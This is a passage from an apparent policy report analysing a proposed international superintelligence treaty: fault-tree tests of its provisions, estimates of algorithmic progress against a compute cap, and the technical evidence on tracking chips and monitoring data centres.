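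This could easily happen in a negotiation, where governments make concessions one at a time and each government can point out that the other safeguard is still there. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), an earlier guide for US nuclear regulators, warns that changing a design creates a new system that needs its own analysis. A four-engine aircraft lands differently after losing one engine, and losing two could leave any of six different systems, depending on which engines failed. By the same reasoning, analysts should repeat the removal test after every concession, using the treaty as it then stands.

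Testing groups of provisions takes more work, but it is feasible. The seven provisions in the example form 21 pairs, and a treaty with fifteen has 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. An analyst who has already found the minimal cut sets doesn't need to test every group, because any removal that opens a route must include at least one whole cut set.

Overlapping provisions can also share a weakness. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three identical components that each fail one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. If 1% of failures come from a shared cause, such as a manufacturing defect, all three fail together about one time in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often.

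The same problem would affect the two inspections. If half of each team's misses had a shared cause, such as a site that neither team had heard of, a hidden data centre would escape both about 11% of the time instead of 4%. A government could also expel every inspector, which would disable both the monitoring and the challenge inspections. A good backup therefore has to work without the suspect country's permission. Barnett suggests satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records, though only as a partial answer for sensitive sites.

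### Barnett's fifteen pathways

The six routes above are invented for teaching, but Barnett has published a much fuller list on a slightly different question. He describes fifteen developments, which he calls pathways, that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later if they decided they had to. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
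|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Erosion of the cap on training | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and heavier use of inference | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development of a dangerous model; its release; release of autonomous models | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence |

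Barnett also marks which pathways may directly cause others and which only make others worse. Eight of the fifteen may directly cause the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, more than may directly cause any other pathway. They include all three hardware failures, better methods, and distributed training (splitting one training run across many small sites). Someone may then release the model, and both its development and its release are almost impossible to reverse. This supports bringing a training cap into force before anyone trains a dangerous model.

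The case for limits on research is less direct but just as strong. In Barnett's scheme, their failure may cause distributed training, algorithmic progress and new paradigms, each of which may lead to a dangerous model. Algorithmic progress and new paradigms are almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a better method. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers for a secret project unnoticed, because there are so few of them. But rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research itself, so a treaty would also need some way to see what AI systems are working on.

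Tracking both existing and new chips is also very important, because losing track of either may directly lead to a dangerous model and makes five other pathways worse. Distributed training, for example, is more dangerous when more chips are unmonitored. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be much easier than finding those already sold. Wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible, but governments with enough political support could still recover chips from hidden facilities.

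Eight pathways may cause or worsen a refusal of international verification, so verification is the provision that other failures most often put at risk. Barnett rates a refusal as reversible because a government can change its mind. Delaying verification could still be unsafe, because a two-year refusal could give someone time to train a dangerous model, and ending the refusal would not undo that.

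Sometimes several provisions could block the same route. Barnett suggests four responses to distributed training: limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and leaving the search to intelligence agencies. A treaty that has to last may need one of these, but no particular one is necessary.

Barnett's own recommendations are milder than any of the draft treaties. Governments would require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers towards renting computing power from cloud companies, and control exports of chip-making equipment. These measures wouldn't stop a large training run today, but they would make it easier to introduce a chip register and a cap on training later, which is useful if governments aren't yet ready to sign anything stronger.

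Barnett's scheme is weaker evidence than its detail suggests. Because it starts from the MIRI draft, it is bound to show that most of that draft's main provisions matter. It also does not rate the strength of each link. Counting links is a rough guide at best, because splitting one pathway into two would change the count.

The scheme isn't a fault tree either, because it doesn't say which causes are sufficient alone and which have to combine, and it contains loops. For example, a dangerous model can undermine restrictions on research, which leads to better methods and then to another dangerous model. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut such loops so that the tree doesn't show a system causing its own failure. But this loop is a large part of what the drafters fear, and cutting it could hide how quickly a treaty might fail.

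### Missing routes and guessed probabilities

A fault tree includes only the failures analysts think are realistic. Suppose the tree lists the six routes, each with a 5% chance of succeeding in a year, but omits a seventh with a 50% chance. The calculated risk would stay at 26% a year, while the true risk would be 63%. The removal test would not reveal the omission, because a provision that blocks only an unlisted route would look useless.

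The illustration has such a gap because it leaves out developers publishing a dangerous model's weights and thieves stealing them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that security measures and limits on open release are essential for most of the plans they compare. Adding a route for stolen or published weights would probably add at least one necessary provision to the list of four.

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. They concentrated on the facilities that states declared and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. They then began to look beyond declared facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now looks at each state as a whole. According to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*, analysts study the plausible paths by which a state could acquire weapons material and set objectives for the steps along each path. Vincze,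 Mesojedec and colleagues describe Pathfinder, a software tool that helps analysts standardise this work and set performance targets for detecting each step.

The probabilities are another weak point. In the six-route example, a guess of 1% a year for each route gives a total of about 6%, and a guess of 10% gives 47%. An expert could defend either, since there is no record of superintelligence treaties to learn from.

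Even engineers who can test real components have had trouble with such figures. Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and the result was so low that NASA avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. But six of the seven crews that set out to land on the moon did so, and all seven came home. At the other extreme, Stamatelatos and colleagues regard calculated risks of one in a billion or less as fictitious.

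The cut sets don't depend on any of these guesses. If the analyst has correctly identified the routes and the provisions that block them, dropping both the inspections and the chip register leaves nothing to block hidden runs, whether the yearly chance of an attempt is 1% or 50%. Conclusions about groups of provisions are therefore more reliable than any estimate of total risk.

### Violators who choose their route

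Unlike a faulty valve, a government that wants to cheat can read the treaty and look for its weakest point. Suppose a violator has a 20% chance of success on each of the six routes, and negotiators then give up whatever guards one of them, making success there certain. A violator who picked a route at random would succeed a third of the time, while one who had read the treaty would choose the unguarded route and succeed every time.

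Fault trees cope badly with secret treaty violations. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to leave out unexpected harmful actions by people because the possibilities are almost unlimited, and secretly breaking a treaty is one such action. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* makes a related criticism of a 2006 bioterrorism study, arguing that event trees with fixed probabilities are not enough when intelligent opponents decide what happens next.

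*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how fixed probabilities can lead to the wrong defence. In its example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if nobody had prepared for it. The defender can either reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or reduce the deaths from each plan to 200,000.

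A defender using conventional analysis expects the attacker to choose B and so spends everything on protecting against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, it switches to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail. Protecting against both plans then saves an average of 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for protecting against B alone. A government could probe a treaty similarly, for instance by setting up a small undeclared cluster and waiting to see whether anyone noticed.

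When a defender can't know what an attacker will learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. For a treaty, this means giving priority to blocking the easiest remaining route. If hidden runs are twenty times as likely to succeed as open ones, better monitoring of declared sites adds little and is the first thing a negotiator should consider conceding. The monitoring still has to be good enough that open runs don't become the easiest route.

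Some nuclear analysts include the violator's choice in the method. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues map every way a state could obtain weapons material as a network: diverting it from declared plants, misusing those plants, importing it secretly or processing it at hidden sites. Experts grade each step for difficulty, time and cost. Software lists all the paths, including unattractive ones that a state might choose because nobody is watching them. Inspectors choose a combination of measures, the state chooses a path or complies, and the analysts look for the cheapest combination that makes compliance the state's best choice.

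An AI treaty could use the same approach, with smuggled chips in place of secret imports and hidden data centres in place of hidden plants. Listner and colleagues calculate the chance that a whole path escapes detection by multiplying the chances of missing each step. They can estimate those chances for declared plants but call estimating them for hidden sites an unsolved problem. This is the method's main difficulty, and an AI treaty would face it too.

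Listner and colleagues suggest four ways to estimate how much hidden activity inspectors would detect, and find fault with each. The simplest assumes that inspectors who use every available measure would detect 90%, the rate they achieve at declared plants, but Listner and colleagues see almost no way to check this. Counting past cases gives too few examples and misses any violation that nobody discovered. Two of the six routes in the illustration depend on the same unknown detection rate. Until someone can estimate it for data centres, nobody can calculate whether inspections could replace a chip register.

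## Measurements of AI progress: whether limits on computing power suffice without limits on research

Dropping the limits on research would probably save more trouble than any other cut to a superintelligence treaty. Governments wouldn't have to decide which research to forbid, and nobody would have to question scientists about their work. But the cut is safe only if better methods do not soon reduce the computing power needed for dangerous training to below the treaty's cap. Researchers' estimates of how fast methods improve differ by a factor of about twenty.

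### How researchers measure better methods

A common measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10^23, the gain is tenfold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with C / f(C) FLOP matches the old one with C, so the gain can differ between small and large training runs. This matters for a treaty.

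The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. They found that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Their estimate for the whole period, about 22,000-fold, works out nearer to 2.5-fold a year. The data cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Such a fit can also wrongly attribute gains from size to better methods, because newer models tend to be larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly rate to about twofold.

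Several other estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's figure of a halving in required compute every eight months, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues derived in another study from falling prices.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for models from 2023 to 2025. It picks out the models that used training compute most efficiently at each date and draws a line through them. This includes gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out. Critics reply that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and that reasoning models get some of their performance from running for longer. The figure also describes catching up, which means using less compute to reproduce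 a capability that another developer already has. A secret project trying to go beyond every existing model might progress more slowly.

Barnett cites the whole range, from threefold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

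These figures mostly describe models from before 2026, and progress has sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

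We can't conclude from the curve alone that methods are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when developers use more compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research and unused computing capacity took effect together. If so, the jump may not last. However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with help from AI, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). METR's finding is a reason to take the higher estimates more seriously, but it does not give a yearly rate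 of improvement in methods.

### How better methods erode a cap

Scher and colleagues leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so the practical problem is what such a cluster could do as methods improve. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

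At that speed, 10^22 operations take about 18 days and 10^24, the banned level, take about five years. With faster, less precise arithmetic, the times would be about a week and two years. If methods improve g-fold each year, after t years the cluster needs 5 / g^t years to match what 10^24 operations could achieve at the start.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
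|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 20 months | 201 days | 67 days |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 18 days | 43 hours |
| 60-fold | 30 days | 12 hours | 12 minutes |

The calculation assumes that the people running the hidden cluster learn each new method at once, that they have enough memory and data, and that new methods help small runs as much as large ones. It also assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate under the treaty. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because researchers collected most of this evidence while the training compute of notable models was growing about fourfold a year.

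Governments could respond by lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters. With threefold progress a year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half years. Tenfold yearly progress would bring it down to one chip in 14 months, and 60-fold progress would do so in eight months. Barnett expects that if methods keep improving, it will at some point become infeasible to control AI through computing power, for example when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model.

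### The case for limiting only computing power

Better methods may depend on computing power, in which case a treaty that made chips scarce would slow research without banning any. The main evidence is a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with modern features removed and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most features individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. From other studies, they estimated that features they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. For small training runs, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

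Most of the rest seems to come from inventions that help more in larger training runs. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, while many older ones used a design called the LSTM. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 2023 compute levels and accounted for a 3,360-fold total gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

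If this is right, a developer confined to small clusters benefits much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. A gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years is at most about 1.5-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found something similar. They took a typical model design and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

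Both experiments were tiny by the standards of a treaty. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, and 16 H100s could perform 10^19 operations in under half an hour. A hidden cluster running for a year would work at a much larger scale, where new methods may help more. Ho and colleagues found that improvements had a negligible effect on how performance grows with scale, but they inferred this from published models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared methods directly.

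Scarce chips would also limit the experiments that researchers need to find better methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had taken a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for research on more capable models, compared with a starting share of 64% for a company in their example. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, by about a year. That would be useful for a short pause, but they think it is most likely insufficient and want governments to spend the year preparing something more durable.

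A cap on the size of each training run would not limit experiments in this way, because researchers could still do as many small runs as they liked. The largest run that Scher and colleagues would exempt from reporting is 10^22 FLOP. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 could together complete a run of that size every 1.6 seconds, and 1% of them could complete about 550 a day. A treaty that relied on scarce computing power to slow research would therefore have to reduce the number of chips or restrict what their owners use them for.

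### Why scarce chips might not be enough

Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale only because they expected to have more compute every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the problem with two simple equations, in which T is training compute, A is the quality of the methods, and C is the resulting capability. The conventional one is

C = A × T,

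and an extreme version of scale dependence is

C = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000 in both equations. If a treaty then holds T at 100 while researchers double A, capability doubles to 20,000 in the first equation and doesn't change in the second. The second equation would make a compute cap very effective. But if researchers can choose what kind of methods to look for, a permanent cap would give them a reason to look for ones that suit small runs. The historical data can't settle this because they come from a period when compute was growing quickly.

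Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the dependence of algorithmic gains on scale matters little if compute is merely frozen. In an example with invented figures, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the methods appear to have improved 3.3-fold. With only 10^25 FLOP, the new methods would do as well as the old ones did with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. A freeze would therefore remove only a small part of each year's progress. A deep cut in compute should remove more, because some methods may help much less in smaller training runs. Davidson imagines one that gives a fourfold gain at 10^25 FLOP but only a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20. A treaty that forced developers back towards smaller runs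 would take away much of that method's value.

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the effect of improvements after pretraining in 19 openly available reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the overall rate for the best open models. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. A limit on post-training compute, like the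 one Scher and colleagues propose, would block some of these gains, but not those that come from using the same compute better.

Average rates also hide the effect of a single large invention. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about 72% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. At 2017 compute levels, it gave a gain of about 77-fold, roughly as much as four years of progress at threefold a year. Some critics of Plan A fear that researchers will publish a learning method so efficient that it makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Barnett considers a new paradigm of this kind more speculative than ordinary progress, but notes that it could make training thresholds obsolete. The measured rates don't measure how likely such a paradigm is, because they all come from deep learning, the family of methods behind current models. A different approach might not need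 AI chips at all.

Distributed training would weaken a cap without reducing the total compute needed. If a hundred unmonitored clusters of 16 chips worked together perfectly, they would perform 10^24 operations in 18 days, instead of the five years a single cluster would take. Slow connections between sites would slow them down somewhat, but under a treaty without research limits, researchers could keep reducing this slowdown.

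Unused discoveries would also pile up during a pause. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise this problem with OpenAI's suggestion that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can monitor their models better. Developers would keep finding better methods, which rivals could steal, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. A compute cap has the same weakness. If methods improved threefold each year for five years, a given amount of compute would achieve what had required 243 times as much at the start. Larsen and colleagues still think the loss limit would do more good than harm, because a temporary delay has value, but they would much prefer one that also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

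### Restrict research, publish it or leave it alone

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and leave other research unrestricted. That boundary is hard to write into law. A rule might require researchers to name a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, or forbid any system that still works well when applied to an unrelated field. But general methods often start with a specific task, as the transformer did with machine translation. One of the MIRI researchers acknowledged in an online discussion that they did not have good answers about the details.

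The measurements make it even harder to decide which research to restrict. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data contributed about three times as much to progress as better models. A ban on new model designs would have missed most of that progress, while a ban on improving datasets would prohibit much harmless work.

Whoever draws the boundary would have considerable power. A committee under pressure from industry could adopt a definition that sounds strict but forbids very little. If the definition is broad, it could stop researchers from publishing evidence that a model is dangerous, since a paper on how a model fails may also show how to improve it. This concern is part of the free-speech objection. Restrictions on communication between researchers would also leave the public less able to judge developers' safety claims. Supporters reply that governments already restrict publication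 about nuclear weapons and military radar. Those restrictions are a reassuring precedent for enforcement, but they cover much narrower subjects than machine learning.

If American and Chinese officials jointly supervised AI laboratories and one laboratory discovered an extremely efficient method, both governments would know it, and either could use it without telling the other. Keeping the method from everyone else would still reduce the number of possible violators, but it might not prevent the violation that matters most, which is secret use by one of the two leading powers.

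Plan A instead makes research public. Anyone could read the code and results that AI researchers see, and could run the same experiments, although the model weights would stay secure. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by a METR employee, explains why this would help regulators. Outside evaluators now have to justify each request for information in advance, and companies can remove parts of what the evaluators want to publish. If research were public, outsiders could look for problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and researchers at rival companies could object as soon as a developer did something dangerous. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research that their competitors could copy. The essay concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

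Publication has a serious drawback for a compute cap, because a hidden project could use the world's best methods without having to develop them. Open publication also helped to produce much of the field's past progress, including the transformer, so publication alone probably would not slow research. One of Plan A's writers has conceded that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation. A critic doubts that regulators could manage this, and imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset that has made its AI more pleasant to use and apparently slightly smarter. Rivals copy something like it before a small, overworked agency has found out what the company did. The critic guesses that such regulation could at most halve the pace of progress, turning a threefold yearly improvement into one of about 1.7-fold.

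"Plan A*", the variant that would leave research alone and restrict the supply of chips, avoids all these disputes about ideas, because governments know how to count and control physical objects such as chips and factories. Its supporter estimated that it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases but gave no calculation. The figures above allow a rough check. Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP when the treaty begins, about ten times the minimum that MIRI gives for GPT-4. A small hidden cluster of sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so methods would have to improve about 500-fold before it could train such a model in that time. That improvement would take at least 15 years only if methods improved by no more than about 1.5-fold a year, and at least 30 years only if they improved by no more than about 1.2-fold a year.

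The estimate is therefore plausible only if scarce chips hold progress to the slowest rate measured at small scale, or below it. Plan A* would also need a very good account of existing chips, because a secret site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, even without better methods.

### How long a compute cap could stand alone

The same assumptions give a rough lifetime for a cap under each estimate. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP at the start and a developer can perform H operations without breaking the cap or getting caught, the cap fails after

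t = ln(10^26 / H) / ln(g) years.

The table shows when an approved run just under 10^24 FLOP becomes dangerous, when 16 hidden H100s could train a dangerous model in a year, and when a single hidden H100 could do so.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | Approved run of 10^24 FLOP | 16 hidden H100s | One hidden H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper limit for small runs | 11 years | 15 years | 22 years |
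| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small runs | 7 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, higher figure | 2 years | 2.7 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, higher figure | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

Governments could deal with the first kind of failure by lowering the cap, and with the second by monitoring smaller clusters. To deal with the third, they would have to account for almost every AI chip in the world. The starting figure of 10^26 is a guess. A tenfold error in it would move every entry in a row by almost six years if progress is 1.5-fold a year, two years if it is threefold, one year if it is tenfold and seven months if it is 60-fold.

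A cap could therefore probably suffice without research limits for a year, unless methods improve at close to the fastest rate and the dangerous level is nearer to 10^25 than 10^26. Barnett's view that governments would likely need such limits after only a few months fits that pessimistic case. A five-year treaty could manage without them if progress were threefold a year and the parties lowered the cap in time, but not if progress were tenfold. Over twenty years, even at the slowest rate in the table, inspectors would end up looking for groups of two or three chips. A treaty of that length therefore needs research limits unless chip scarcity holds progress to about 1.35-fold a year or less, and nobody has shown that it would. At 1.35-fold, 16 hidden chips would still be too few to reach the dangerous level after twenty years.

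METR's finding has no row in the table, but it affects which row is more credible. If OpenAI's loss is falling faster because AI is helping to find better methods, the tenfold row may be a better guide than the threefold one. AI systems could then continue that work in legal data centres unless the treaty prohibited it. If gw's explanation is right, the older estimates may still hold. Negotiators who can't agree on research limits could instead agree to limits that take effect only if the compute needed for a given capability falls faster than an agreed rate. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but the limits would come too late for any method researchers had already published.

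## Technical evidence on verification: what inspectors must be able to see

How long a compute cap can last depends partly on how many chips stay hidden, and therefore on what inspectors can see. A treaty could require inspectors to locate chips already sold, track new ones, monitor what chips do, visit suspected sites at short notice and check what researchers are working on. Nobody has run such a system for AI, so the evidence comes from practice in other industries, some prototypes and a good deal of informed guesswork. It is much stronger for large data centres than for small ones.

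### Locating existing chips

One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can see the large transmission lines that a site of that size needs and the heat it gives off. Its owner has often announced it as well. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, informants and interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres.

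Scher and colleagues give a timetable for registering clusters of each size and rate how useful each method would be to international inspectors:

| H100-equivalents in cluster | Time to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Satellite images | Sales records | Site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
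| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No use | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | No use | No use | No use |

The timetable covers clusters from 10,000 chips down to 16, reaching each size at about the time a cluster that large could finish a banned training run. The ratings are the drafters' judgement, since nobody has run a trial. The timetable conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to bring in every cluster above 16 chips.

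With today's training methods, the largest clusters matter most and are also the easiest to find. Suppose again that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and that chips run at 40% of full speed. Ten thousand hidden H100s would need about nine and a half months to train it, and 1,000 would need about eight years. But if better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, after two years the 1,000 chips could train it in less than eleven months. The less able inspectors are to find small clusters, the more a treaty needs limits on research into such methods.

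The search for old chips seems hard to replace. Software updates that make chips report their location might help with private owners, but current chips lack this feature, and Scher and colleagues doubt that it would withstand a determined state. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes making the leading chip producers hand over production and sales records, and comparing these with the chips each country declares. This would show roughly how many chips were missing, but not where they were. Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, equal to 0.6% to 6% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

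Satellite images reveal few secrets, but sales records can identify customers, including classified government programmes. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of the records instead of reading them all. Military data centres are the hardest case. Barnett points out that even a government that has hidden nothing must prove this to its rivals, and may refuse to let them in.

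### Tracking new chips, and whether that would be enough

New chips are much easier to follow. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk given shortly before the MIRI draft appeared, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. Under the draft, inspectors would follow the processors and their memory through packaging, testing and assembly until the finished chips reached a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates the plan, but tracking new chips remains the most practical verification duty. It is also one of the least intrusive, because inspectors learn who buys chips without learning what the buyers do with them.

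Even if a ban on making AI chips replaced the tracking, inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that production had stopped. Both designs therefore need some monitoring of chip factories.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on their number, not their share of the world's total. Tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones, but tracking only new chips would leave that danger in place even after old chips had become a tiny part of the total. Suppose a government hides 160,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the hidden chips will make up only about 0.03% of it three years later, but they could still perform 10^26 operations in 18 days. If training methods had also improved threefold a year, the chips would need only 16 hours to train a model as capable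 as one that took 18 days at the start.

The case for ignoring old chips is stronger if the treaty lets lawful AI keep improving, as Plan A does until the mid-2030s. A secret project with 0.03% of the world's computing power would probably fall far behind, and governments might be able to defend against it with their own, better AI. Under a halt, lawful AI stops improving, so a secret project could catch up and overtake it. A halt may also limit chip production, in which case new chips would take longer to outnumber the old ones.

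Old chips also wear out, typically after a few years. If half of the 160,000 failed every three years and the owner couldn't replace them, about 16,000 would be left after ten years and 1,600 after twenty. If methods didn't improve, the 16,000 would need six months to perform 10^26 operations and the 1,600 would need five years. Under a treaty with strict research limits, old chips could therefore become less of a concern over time, but the risk from them would be greatest in the first decade.

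### Monitoring what chips do

At a declared site, inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, preferably without reading confidential data. Researchers have suggested several ways to do this:

- **Outside measurements.** Power use, heat and network traffic give clues about what chips are doing.
- **Slow connections.** In large training runs, groups of chips process different data and constantly exchange updates. In inference, the groups have little to exchange, so slow cables between them would allow inference but make large training runs very inefficient.
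- **Repeat runs.** The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a small part of it elsewhere to see whether the results match.
- **Reporting by the chips themselves.** This could give the most detail, but it has to work even when the state that controls the chips wants to cheat.

Barnett describes the work so far as prototypes and demonstrations that can't yet be relied on against a state. Slow connections would also work less well if researchers got better at training across scattered sites, so this method partly depends on limits on research. Scher and colleagues mention less secure on-chip mechanisms that might be ready in months. They hope owners could retrofit existing chips with better mechanisms in one to two years, but only after someone has developed the technology and inspectors have located the chips.

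AI Frontiers argues that governments needn't wait. Its proposal for "whole-lab inspection" would put American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, most of which the companies already keep, and could use AI to search them. The inspectors could enforce rules that can't be enforced using outside measurements, such as a ban on AI carrying out research without human direction.

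Each country would then see almost everything the other's AI companies know. AI Frontiers replies that spies, hackers and departing employees already carry these secrets across borders, but it gives no figures. Even if they do, many governments and companies would object to handing the secrets over officially. The inspectors would also learn methods that a treaty with research limits is meant to keep from spreading.

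METR has tried something similar on a small scale, though with a willing company and for a different purpose. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and holding about fifteen interviews. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence the evaluators saw but couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Treaty inspectors could have fuller access and a simpler job, since a large training run is easier to recognise than a change in the pace of research. But they would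 have to allow for a company and its government working together to deceive them.

No single monitoring method is necessary, because owners could always switch their chips off instead. But if people are to keep using AI, governments will have to accept either immature monitoring technology or very intrusive inspections for at least the first few years.

### Inspecting suspected sites

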